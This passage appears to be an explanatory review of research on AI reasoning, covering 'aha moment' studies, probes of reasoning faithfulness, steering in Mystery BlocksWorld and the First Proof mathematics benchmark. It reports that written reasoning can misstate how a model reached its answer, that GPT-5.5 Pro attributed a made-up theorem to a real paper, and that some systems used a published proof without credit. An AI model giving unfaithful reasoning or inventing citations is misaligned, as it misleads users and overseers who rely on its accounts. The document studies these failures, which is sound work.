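Most of the solutions came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model that the researchers trained on each task by reinforcement learning. They collected its solutions at 20 stages of training and also tested two somewhat larger models on the mathematics problems.

A solution counted as containing a shift if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model then changed its plan, for instance from completing the square to factoring. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 solutions, but pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time, so people don't find the distinction clear either.

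| Model | Task | Solutions with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
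| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are rare and seldom help. Their headline comparison pools the three tasks for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right in 2.6% of the solutions with a shift and 16.4% of the others. But about 83% of those shifts happened on Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without one.

The mathematics results are more informative. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 points to 8, so more than half of it arose because the model changed course more often on problems that were hard for it. The remaining 8 points don't show that changing course does harm, because a model usually changes course when something has already gone wrong, while the attempts without a shift include all those that went well from the start.

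On the crosswords, solutions with a shift were right twice as often as those without one. Among attempts at the same clue, the advantage was only about 3 points, which could be chance. The crossword prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so in these solutions the phrase may only show that the model was following instructions.

A stricter definition of an "aha moment" required that the model had failed the problem at every earlier stage of training, had rarely changed course on it, and now did better in attempts where it changed course. Such cases were very rare, and a single lucky attempt could produce one, because the model made only eight attempts at each stage. In one case, the model had to minimise 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. Seven attempts failed. In the eighth, the model first got infinity, then switched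 to the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means and got the correct answer, 64. This inequality is a standard technique for problems of this kind, so even a successful shift can be recall of a method.

These results may not carry over to stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer problems here than GPT-4o, which isn't trained to reason at length. The prompt's 750-token limit presumably held R1 back. The paper is also inconsistent about how often R1 changed course, reporting at most 0.25% of solutions in the main text and about 5% in the tables.

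In another experiment, the models tried each problem again with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.2, and the gain on crosswords was less than half a point. Qwen2.5-1.5B could evidently solve more problems than it did at first. But an instruction to think step by step can help by itself, so the improvement doesn't show that the model found a new representation.

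### First answers and final answers

A better way to judge whether changes of course help is to compare the first answer a model considers with its final one, because both come from the same attempt. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares these answers for eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the shape, position or sound of written characters spells out a word or phrase. Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones. The table shows seven of the models.

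| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Improvements not kept | Visible reasoning per puzzle (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 13.5% | 7.7% | 154 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 15.9% | 10.8% | 105 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 310 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 42.8% | 14.0% | 1,492 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 58.4% | 24.5% | 1,311 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | 32.9% | 19,205 |
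| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 13,898 |

The accuracy columns cover only puzzles for which both answers were available, which is why Doubao's figures are much higher than its 41.2% on the full set. An improvement here means the model reached a better answer, found more of the relevant clues or used them more consistently. The models often lost these improvements.

The gains suggest that recent models do correct themselves on problems that call for reinterpretation, but the source of the better answers is unclear. Many of the puzzles came from public websites, so noticing a clue may just have led the model to retrieve an answer it had already seen.

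### Right answers that models wrote down and dropped

The Japanese riddles show a similar pattern. Mizumoto and colleagues searched the written reasoning behind four models' wrong answers for the correct answer. They found it in 39% of cases for Grok 4, 31% for DeepSeek-R1, 25% for Claude Opus 4 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call this *verification failure* and argue that it counts against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answer should have been more likely to give it as its final answer.

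The count came from a program that searched for the exact text of the answer, so a model that listed twenty animals would get credit for the right one even if it had no reason to prefer it. Gemini's rate may be low because it usually reasoned in English, while the answers are in Japanese. Mizumoto and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound because the search misses answers in different wording, but incidental mentions push the rates up.

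A model that seriously considered the right word but didn't choose it may have failed to reframe the riddle, rather than failed to check its answer. It could have reached the word by association without seeing the pun, which would have left it little reason to choose that word. The argument against memorisation is also weaker than it looks, because a faint memory could bring up a word without making the model confident in it.

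### What people say when they find the trick

People's speech is a useful comparison because an experimenter can control whether participants have met a trick before. Nasvytis and Fan recorded participants thinking aloud as they worked on the matchstick equations. On the first problem they solved, participants talked for a larger share of the time and considered about two fewer possible moves than on the problems they had failed before it. This happened whether or not all the problems needed the same trick.

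After that first success, speech kept changing only in the group whose problems shared a trick. These people talked more, considered even fewer moves, and more often named the kind of problem they were facing, with such remarks rising from 0.3% to 2.1% of what they said. A classifier could tell their first success from their later ones 55% of the time, compared with 49% for the other group and 50% for guessing.

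The change at the first success is weak evidence of restructuring. Every failed problem ran for the full four minutes, so people had more time to try moves and to fall silent than on the problems they solved. Nasvytis and Fan also used the first success as a stand-in for restructuring and did not ask people whether they felt a sudden insight. The lasting change is better evidence that people had learned something reusable, because it depended on whether the trick came up again.

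They also trained classifiers to tell, from the content of what people said about a problem, whether the speaker belonged to the group that had already met its trick. Accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing, even though one group could reuse the trick and the other had to find it. An average of only 38 people attempted each problem, so a larger study might find a difference. But if the difference is this hard to detect in people whose history is known, a transcript alone is unlikely to reveal whether a model reused a trick or found it.

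The design of the test could be more useful than the transcripts. A tester could give a model one series of problems that share an unusual trick, and another in which each problem needs a different trick. If accuracy rose after the first success only in the series with the shared trick, the model had probably not been using the trick from the start. But it might already have known the trick and needed one success to be reminded that it applied.

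### When written reasoning misreports the process

A further difficulty with models is that their written reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained *probes*, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its activations. The probes could often identify the answer long before another model reading only the text could.

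The gap was largest on easy MMLU questions that mostly test recall. A model can therefore settle on a remembered answer early and go on writing what looks like a derivation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the written reasoning lagged less behind the activations.

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) measures how much each written step affects the final answer. On MATH, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect. Deleting the least influential half of the steps largely preserved the models' accuracy.

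Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" remarks occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the answer the model favoured, so such remarks seem to reflect real uncertainty rather than pretence. But a model can change its answer without changing how it represents the problem, for example by correcting an arithmetic mistake.

Some models produce hardly any visible reasoning to examine. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning in *AhaPro* averaged 105 characters per puzzle, about one short sentence, so the model could easily have changed its representation of a puzzle without any sign of the change appearing in the text.

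### Block-stacking under misleading names

If the text is unreliable, researchers can look for a change of representation in the activations. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tried this with BlocksWorld, a standard planning task. The solver must rearrange a few blocks into given stacks, moving one at a time and never moving a block with another on top. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps these rules but gives the actions and conditions unrelated names.

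| Ordinary BlocksWorld | Mystery BlocksWorld |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome |
| Unstack a block from another | Feast |
| Block A is on block C | Block A craves block C |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A and A on C. In the ordinary version, the solver unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A, stacks it on C, and then stacks B on A. In the renamed version, the same plan begins with "feast C from A" and "succumb C". The prompt lists what each action requires and what it changes, so the solver can work out the plan without knowing that the objects are blocks.

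QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the renamed ones. It typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it succeeded on the renamed puzzles. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried other sets of names, its accuracy was 5% with gardening terms such as "plant" and "harvest", 29% with invented words such as "grample", and 48% with a mixture that included "whisper" and "banish". They suggest that related names are harder to detach from their usual meanings.

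Accuracy rose to 65% when the names were random strings such as "tltezi". In these cases the model wrote that the task was BlocksWorld, translated the terms back and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that some version of Mystery BlocksWorld was in the model's training data. They left these names out of the rest of their analysis.

To follow the representations, they recorded the activations wherever the model wrote the name of an action, and averaged them for each action over many puzzles. They then subtracted the average across all actions, leaving a *vector* (a list of numbers) that represented what set each action apart. Early in the reasoning, "attack" and the other words that replaced "pick up" under different naming schemes had rather different vectors. These vectors became more alike as the reasoning went on, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens, while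 the vectors for different actions moved apart. The vectors for renamed actions also became more like those for the same actions in ordinary BlocksWorld.

Converging vectors show that a model has picked up how a word is being used, but not that it worked out the solution. QwQ comes to represent "attack" by its role in the puzzle, which looks much like restructuring. But the same thing happened, slightly more slowly, when Kharlapenko and colleagues fed QwQ's written reasoning to the base model it was developed from, which was only processing QwQ's solution.

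### Inserting later representations early

To test whether the new vectors help to solve the puzzle, Kharlapenko and colleagues took them from about 7,000 tokens into successful attempts and inserted them early in attempts at other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. This kind of intervention is called *steering*. Wherever the name of an action or condition appeared, they changed the activation at one layer of the network:

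new activation = ⅔ × original activation + ⅓ × inserted vector

They then rescaled the result to its original size and let the model carry on.

The paper's most prominent result, a rise in accuracy from 33% to 43%, comes from a single set of names (the one in the table above) and about 100 puzzles, so it amounts to roughly ten more puzzles solved. It is also the best result from four layers. Across 14 sets of names, the average gain at a given layer was between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points.

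The researchers tested two kinds of vector at each of the four layers. One came from puzzles with the same names, and the other was an average over all the sets of names. All eight average gains were positive, but only three, of 1.4 to 1.8 points, were statistically significant by the usual test. None would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests.

In the control interventions, random vectors of the same size also improved accuracy in the early layers, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading meanings of the words. At layer 20, the random vectors made no clear difference (−0.4 points), while the real vectors added 1.6 to 1.8 points.

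In another control, each action received a different action's vector. This should hurt performance if the model needs the right meaning for each action. It did in the middle layers, but in the late layers the mismatched vectors helped about as much as the correct ones, so the gains there can't depend on matching each action to its own role. This control covered fewer layers and sets of names than the main experiment, so its results are less certain.

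Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that subtracting the correct vectors from the activations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. Together, the experiments suggest that the later representations contribute slightly to solving the puzzles, mainly through the middle of the network.

### New structure or a familiar one

Even a large effect would not show where the representation came from. A model should end up treating "attack" like "pick up" whether it builds an abstract picture of the puzzle from its rules or recognises BlocksWorld and recalls how it works. The vectors should converge on those of the ordinary game in both cases, so the likelihood ratio for that result is close to 1.

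Kharlapenko and colleagues think the model was searching for solutions rather than remembering them, because it never mentioned BlocksWorld except when the names were random strings. Its much longer reasoning supports this view, since it solved the puzzles quickly when it recognised them. But the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise BlocksWorld, as it was with the renamed arithmetic. A model might also recognise the structure gradually and only in part.

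Changing a rule would also help separate the two explanations here. For example, the rules could require the solver to place each unstacked block on another block instead of on the table. In puzzles that were still solvable, a model that had recognised BlocksWorld would tend to propose the forbidden move, and its vector for "feast" should stay close to the one for ordinary unstacking. A model that worked from the stated rules should avoid that move, and its vector for "feast" might end up further from the one for ordinary unstacking.

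## First Proof: unpublished problems that need a known result in a new setting

Testers can also avoid memorised answers by using problems whose solutions nobody has published. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, takes such problems from current research. In its second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, four AI systems attempted ten problems that the contributors had solved but not made public. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the problems and results.

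Some of these problems test reapplication, because a system can solve them by adapting a published theorem or proof.

### Choosing the problems

Each problem had to require an unusual idea and have a proof of at most eight pages that had never been made public. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except through a service that kept no data. Before the test, they wrote a statement describing what was new in their argument, how the proof worked and how hard it had been to find.

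In late April, the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, to remove any that a standard method or a similar published proof would solve. Two were removed at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and for the other, a search with a language model found a reference that quickly led to the answer. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that First Proof kept.

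The trials were an imperfect filter. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, one of the contributors, recalls about 20 candidate problems and says that the trial models made no web queries. The trials could therefore have missed a paper that a system with web access would find. They also didn't include GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, because it wasn't available without data retention.

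GPT-5.5 Pro took part in the test and answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three systems were *harnesses*, meaning software that calls a model many times, splits up the work and checks the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and timeouts corrupted part of its run.

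Each system had one attempt and up to 24 hours, without human help. First Proof ran the tests on its own servers, where the systems had limited ability to fetch papers, so they could look up published work as well as recall it. Expert referees then assessed the proofs and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
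|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 2: Möbius bands | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Rejected |
| Problem 3: weighted votes | Minor revisions | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Problem 4: maps between boxes | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Problem 5: a random equation | Essentially flawless | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Passes on all ten problems | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
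| Total cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of a technical fault. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results, and Problem 2 is their main example.

### A Möbius band made of triangles

A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends glued together. Making one gets harder as the strip gets shorter. In 1977, Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide, if the paper can't stretch or pass through itself. Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof in 2025. Mathematicians already knew how to make bands with any length-to-width ratio above √3.

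For First Proof, Schwartz changed the material to a strip one unit wide made of triangles, each with one side along an edge of the strip and two sides crossing it. When the strip becomes a band, every triangle stays flat, but the side along the edge gets shorter and the two crossing sides get longer. The band still can't pass through itself. The task is to prove that √3 is again the limit, meaning that no such band can have a smaller ratio, but some have ratios arbitrarily close to √3.

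Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it is about paper that doesn't stretch or shrink. He wrote in advance that a solver would have to find a new proof or recognise that his article was relevant, understand it and translate its argument to the new setting. He expected a good graduate student who knew the article to manage this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

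Schwartz's argument centres on two straight segments, A and B, that run across the strip. In the finished band, they lie in one plane, at right angles, without crossing each other. A variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result in topology, shows that every band contains such a pair.

The rest is school geometry. A and B form a rough T, with B as the bar and A as the stem, though there may be a gap between them or the stem may be off centre. The strip has length β, and B slants by a distance b, measured along the strip. In the flat strip, B was √(1 + b²) long and A was at least 1. Both are longer in the band.

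A Möbius band has only one edge, a loop that connects each end of A to each end of B. In the flat strip, the two stretches of edge that meet at one end of A have total length β − b, and the two that meet at the other end have total length β + b. All four stretches get shorter in the band.

The two stretches from the near end of the stem must still reach both ends of the bar, so their total is more than √(1 + b²). The far end is at least one unit further from the line of the bar, so the total there is more than √(5 + b²). The band can be shortest when the far end has the larger total, which gives two conditions:

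β > √(1 + b²) + b

β > √(5 + b²) − b

As b increases, the first bound rises and the second falls. Both equal √3 at b = 1/√3, so β must be greater than √3. If the near end has the larger total instead, β must be greater than √5.

This calculation still works if the lengths change, as long as the edge doesn't get longer and the crossing segments don't get shorter. Schwartz's new rules guarantee both, so a solver who knows his paper can reuse this part of the proof. Finding A and B takes more work, because the published argument relies on facts about smooth surfaces that don't apply to a band made of triangles.

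### Three translations of one proof

All three systems that solved Problem 2 followed Schwartz's published argument. ProofCouncil adapted parts of his paper line by line, including the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and the labels B, T, D and H, but didn't cite it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's paper. GPT-5.5 Pro cited his paper only as background for the second half of the proof. Momus applied Schwartz's theorem as though it already covered the new bands, and the referees rejected its solution.

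The four matching labels are strong evidence that ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness used Schwartz's paper, either from training or from a search during the test. Someone who found the argument independently would be very unlikely to choose the same labels.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run of another UCLA harness, Ansatz, on the same problems with web access turned off. Ansatz produced a proof of Problem 2 that its own checking model accepted, which suggests that a search may not be necessary. But First Proof had published the solutions three months earlier, so the model may have seen them in training.

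The successful systems still did more than copy. The problem does not mention paper or Möbius bands, though the half twist appears in its formulas and √3 is a strong clue. A system had to recognise the connection and then rebuild part of the proof for a different class of maps. This is reapplication, and most of the difficult ideas came from the published paper.

The second half of ProofCouncil's solution, which has to show that bands can come arbitrarily close to the limit, surprised the referees more. ProofCouncil built these bands from six triangles, whereas the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro started from a known smooth band and approximated it with triangles.

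Adapting a known proof can be much harder than it was here. Problem 10 required a result about von Neumann algebras, which are collections of operators on an infinite-dimensional space. One of its contributors had already co-published the corresponding argument for groups, but had warned that arguments about groups often don't carry over directly. No system passed. ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro used a workable strategy but didn't properly prove the technical steps.

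### A conjecture that no system recognised

Problem 3 is easiest to picture as a shareholders' vote. Each shareholder independently votes yes with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the yes voters hold at least a fraction p of the shares with probability at least p, however the shares are divided.

Two simple examples rule out most large values of p. If two people hold half the shares each and p is between 1/2 and 1, both must vote yes, which has probability p², less than p. If three people hold a third each and p is between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must vote yes, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, also less than p in this range. Values up to 1/3 are harder to settle.

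Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, said in advance that their main idea was a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture says that if n numbers have a sum of at least zero and n is at least 4k, then at least (n−1 choose k−1) of the groups of k numbers also have a sum of at least zero. Since (n−1 choose k−1) is exactly k/n of all such groups, this suggests the connection to the vote with p = k/n.

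Mathematicians have proved only part of the conjecture. Milojević and Sudakov used a weak version, proved by Alexey Pokrovskiy, to show that the answer to the question about the vote is yes for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that the answer is also yes for every p up to 1/3, but that proving this may be about as hard as proving the full conjecture. Problem 3 therefore had no complete answer for the systems to match.

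None of the systems made the link, but ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k, where k is at least 6. The referees thought the second result was new. When k is even, the first result already covers 2/k, so the new values are 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on. The contributors' proof covers these only when k is astronomically large.

ProofCouncil's main tool was a criterion about colourings that, after a trivial change of scale, is an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The system had put the problem into a form to which Pokrovskiy's theorem applies, but it failed to retrieve the theorem and so missed all other values of p below 10⁻⁴⁶. In Problem 2, by contrast, recognising a published argument supplied most of the solution.

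The 2/k family is better evidence of a new argument than the Möbius proofs, because the referees knew of no published source for it. The 1/k family is weaker evidence, because Momus reproduced, without citation, an argument that Noga Alon and colleagues had already published for those values.

The UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Pro produced purported solutions to the problem up to 1/3. Both solutions relied on two lemmas that don't appear in the works they cited. A slightly weaker form of one of GPT-5.5 Pro's lemmas would be a version of another open conjecture.

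### A new proof and an invented theorem

Problem 5, from Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti, concerns an equation for a random curve with fixed ends. The curve is like a string shaken by random noise, with an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether the string can have more than one statistical equilibrium, meaning a distribution of shapes that stays the same over time, and the answer is that it cannot.

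The contributors state that the push is too irregular for the classical methods. One such method uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with the same process under an additional push. The contributors used newer methods based on the string's behaviour over long times. They also needed estimates from a *stochastic sewing lemma*, a tool, not standard in this area, for controlling the sum of many small random effects. The proof took them four to five weeks.

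ProofCouncil applied the sewing lemma differently. It first showed that the total effect of the push over time is small, even though the push is extremely irregular. It could then use Girsanov's theorem after all, and compare the string with a simpler one that has no push and a known equilibrium. Its proof also gives a stronger intermediate result than the contributors' own. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

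ProofCouncil can't have copied this proof from the contributors' solution, which was unpublished and took another route. But the tools were all available in the literature, and the question cites a paper co-written by Khoa Lê, whose version of the sewing lemma ProofCouncil used. The citation may have helped it find the lemma.

The proof is a clear case of reapplication, and arguably of reframing too. Looking at the accumulated effect of the push, instead of the push at each moment, made the classical method available. But the sewing lemma is a tool for studying accumulated effects, so thinking of the lemma would give a solver much of this change of view.

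The same underlying model failed in the other two systems. The UCLA harness listed conditions that would imply the result but didn't prove any of them. GPT-5.5 Pro misquoted a theorem at the hardest step, claiming that a property holds everywhere when the theorem guarantees it only *almost* everywhere. ProofCouncil spent $313 on this problem and GPT-5.5 Pro spent $11, so the extra work may explain their different results. Chance could also explain them, since each system made only one attempt.

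Problem 4, from Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is about maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that don't increase the area of any surface. The solver must prove that if the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's, the first box is still large enough in at least one of two other respects.

GPT-5.5 Pro began with a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the rest of its answer was a trivial deduction. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but the paper contains no such statement. The system had therefore neither retrieved a proof nor devised one. A reader who trusted the citation would have thought that it had found a published result that solved the problem, and the April trials were meant to remove problems of that kind.

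No system solved Problem 4. ProofCouncil made some real progress and used several of the ideas in Guth's solution, but not the most novel one. Ansatz later produced a proof that its checking model accepted, but Guth's solution was public by then.

### Comparing a proof with an idea registered in advance

When a contributor identifies the crucial step before the test, that partly answers Wolf and colleagues' objection about redescribing solutions afterwards. Schwartz also wrote in advance that a proof resembling his would suggest that the system had translated his paper, while a different proof would suggest that it had found its own approach.

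The statements also give details that a pass verdict does not. For example, they show that ProofCouncil passed Problem 3 without using the contributors' main idea.

When a system fails, a statement of the steps a proof requires can help locate the difficulty. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang divided Problem 8, about structures called matroids, into three steps: seeing that the answer was yes, constructing a certain map, and verifying that the map had the required properties. They estimated that an advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps but only a 40–50% chance of managing the verification. No system passed, but a score of zero for each would hide how their failures differed. Momus tried to prove a false statement, while ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro each asserted a crucial step without an adequate proof.

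But contributors can misjudge how new their own ideas are. Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński took several days to find the example that solves Problem 1, about symmetries of infinite structures. They considered the example novel because it avoided the usual methods, but one referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain recent papers well could solve the problem in a few hours. The statement is therefore a good record of what was new to the contributors, but graders still have to search the literature.

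A statement also covers only one way to prove the result. The statement for Problem 5 shows that ProofCouncil's proof differed from the contributors', but not whether a similar proof existed elsewhere. First Proof had to rely on the referees' knowledge of the field to judge that.

### Published methods behind unpublished answers

In its report on the second batch, Nature emphasised that the problems were not in the systems' training data. The methods may well have been, since Schwartz's argument had appeared in a leading journal, and Pokrovskiy's theorem and the sewing lemma were also in print.

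*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises the mathematician Terence Tao's view that contamination in mathematics is a matter of degree. At one end, the complete solution is already in the literature. Towards the other, a solution combines known results and techniques in ways that can count as genuine research. Although both answers were unpublished, ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 belongs near the second end, while its lower bound in Problem 2 is much closer to the first.

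Any system that knew Schwartz's paper and could adapt it would probably have produced the Möbius proofs, so they provide little evidence about whether the same system could have found the two perpendicular segments without the paper. To test that, a contributor would need a problem whose central idea is also missing from the literature, which is very hard to confirm.

### Nine out of ten in October

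First Proof repeated the test in October 2026 with ten new problems and newer models. The contributors' proofs could now be up to 12 pages. Each of the five systems described in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) again had one attempt. The referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

| System | Main model | Correct solutions |
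|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that every problem was solved by at least one system. Siege declined to answer five of them, a reasonable choice because wrong answers could now earn negative scores. OpenAI's model solved two more problems than its predecessor did in June, and its total cost fell from $117 to $36. The problems and the scoring had changed, so these figures don't measure progress exactly, but solving nine of ten unpublished research problems is a large advance on June's results.

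The scores don't show how many of the nine were translations of a known argument, as in Problem 2, or new combinations of tools, as in Problem 5. Four systems received full marks on a problem about "rhizomic topology" and another about "hyperfield cubes", but those problems may have resembled published ones or just been easier. Only ProofCouncil solved the ones about "flow entropy" and "Tyurin mirrors", but a problem can be difficult because it needs a long calculation, not only because it needs a new representation. The contributors again registered statements in advance, so comparing each proof with the registered idea and the nearest published work could distinguish these cases.

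The systems could also have looked up papers during the test, because ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean all had web search. Jiang and colleagues tested this indirectly by running Ansatz on the same problems with GPT-6 Astra and no web access. Ansatz's checking model accepted complete solutions to nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved. GPT-6 Astra was available before First Proof released the solutions, so it is unlikely to have learned them in training.

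This suggests that the systems could solve most of the problems without searching the web, though they could still have remembered published methods. The comparison isn't exact, because Ansatz kept working on two problems after its original time limit. No expert has graded Ansatz's proofs, and some may depend on published theorems that it cited from memory and could not look up. GPT-5.5 Pro invented a proposition in Problem 4, which is a good reason to check Ansatz's citations before counting its proofs as correct.

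## How graders judge whether a proof contains a new idea

In First Proof's second batch, ProofCouncil passed Problem 2 by adapting a published proof and Problem 5 with an argument the referees considered new. Each counts as one correct solution, so readers have to judge how original the proofs are from the referees' comments, which depend on what those referees knew.

### The first batch, without referees

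First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal challenge. Eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research and gave the public a week to solve them. Participants then discussed their answers on a message board, and nobody checked how they had produced them.

The organisers themselves also tested language models on the problems. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models wrote confident proofs for all ten but got only two right. A nearly identical proof of one of those two turned out to exist already. A sketch of the proof for another problem was in an archived copy of its contributor's website, but the models couldn't complete it. Even specialists who choose a problem because its solution is unpublished can miss an earlier source.

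OpenAI entered with an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the human supervision as limited. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

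Human help in choosing a strategy matters more for judging a proof's originality than its correctness, which doesn't depend on who suggested the approach. If a model proposes several strategies and a mathematician recognises which one is worth pursuing, the model had the idea but the mathematician saw its value. Graders can't tell from the finished text who did which.

Even the correctness of some proofs was hard to establish. OpenAI at first thought its solution to the second problem was probably right, but later accepted that it was wrong. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos put "AI-solved" in quotation marks when describing their own two solutions, which were still under audit. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to vet, and in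 some cases couldn't tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

### Anonymous solutions and four verdicts

For the second batch, First Proof ran the systems itself and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgments, and the editors then combined their recommendations into a single verdict.

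| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Rejected | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the editors told them to treat it as minor if they would trust any mathematician in the field to fix it without their reviewing the correction.

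The referees gave the most weight to correctness. First Proof also asked them to comment on whether the ideas were new and whether the solution credited earlier work. But a correct and comprehensible solution received a verdict of at least minor revisions, which counted as a pass, however bad its citations were. Uncredited borrowing could keep a solution from the top verdict, but it didn't always, since two of the five essentially flawless solutions left out a relevant reference.

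The rule is reasonable for testing whether AI systems can prove research-level statements, but it means the headline score doesn't measure originality. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author's submission for using Schwartz's paper without credit, as ProofCouncil did in Problem 2. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the paper about the system, counts that solution among the six that were correct up to minor revisions, which is accurate under First Proof's rules.

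### Two resemblances in Problem 1

Problem 1 is about the symmetries of infinite structures. A simple example is the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, with only the relation "comes next". Shifting every number by the same amount, such as up by five, preserves this relation. Every symmetry of this structure is a shift, so knowing where a symmetry sends 0 is enough to work out where it sends every other number.

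The contributors, Slaman and Kalociński, asked roughly whether there is a structure where each symmetry can be defined effectively from some finite set of elements, but no single finite set works for all of them. There is, and their example is a modified version of the rational numbers under addition.

| System | Verdict | What the referees compared it with | Citation fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Minor revisions | The contributors' unpublished solution | None |
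| UCLA harness | Minor revisions | Published work by Turetsky and others | Missing references |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Minor revisions | The same published work | Missing references |
| Momus | Rejected | Nothing, as it tried to prove that no such structure exists | – |

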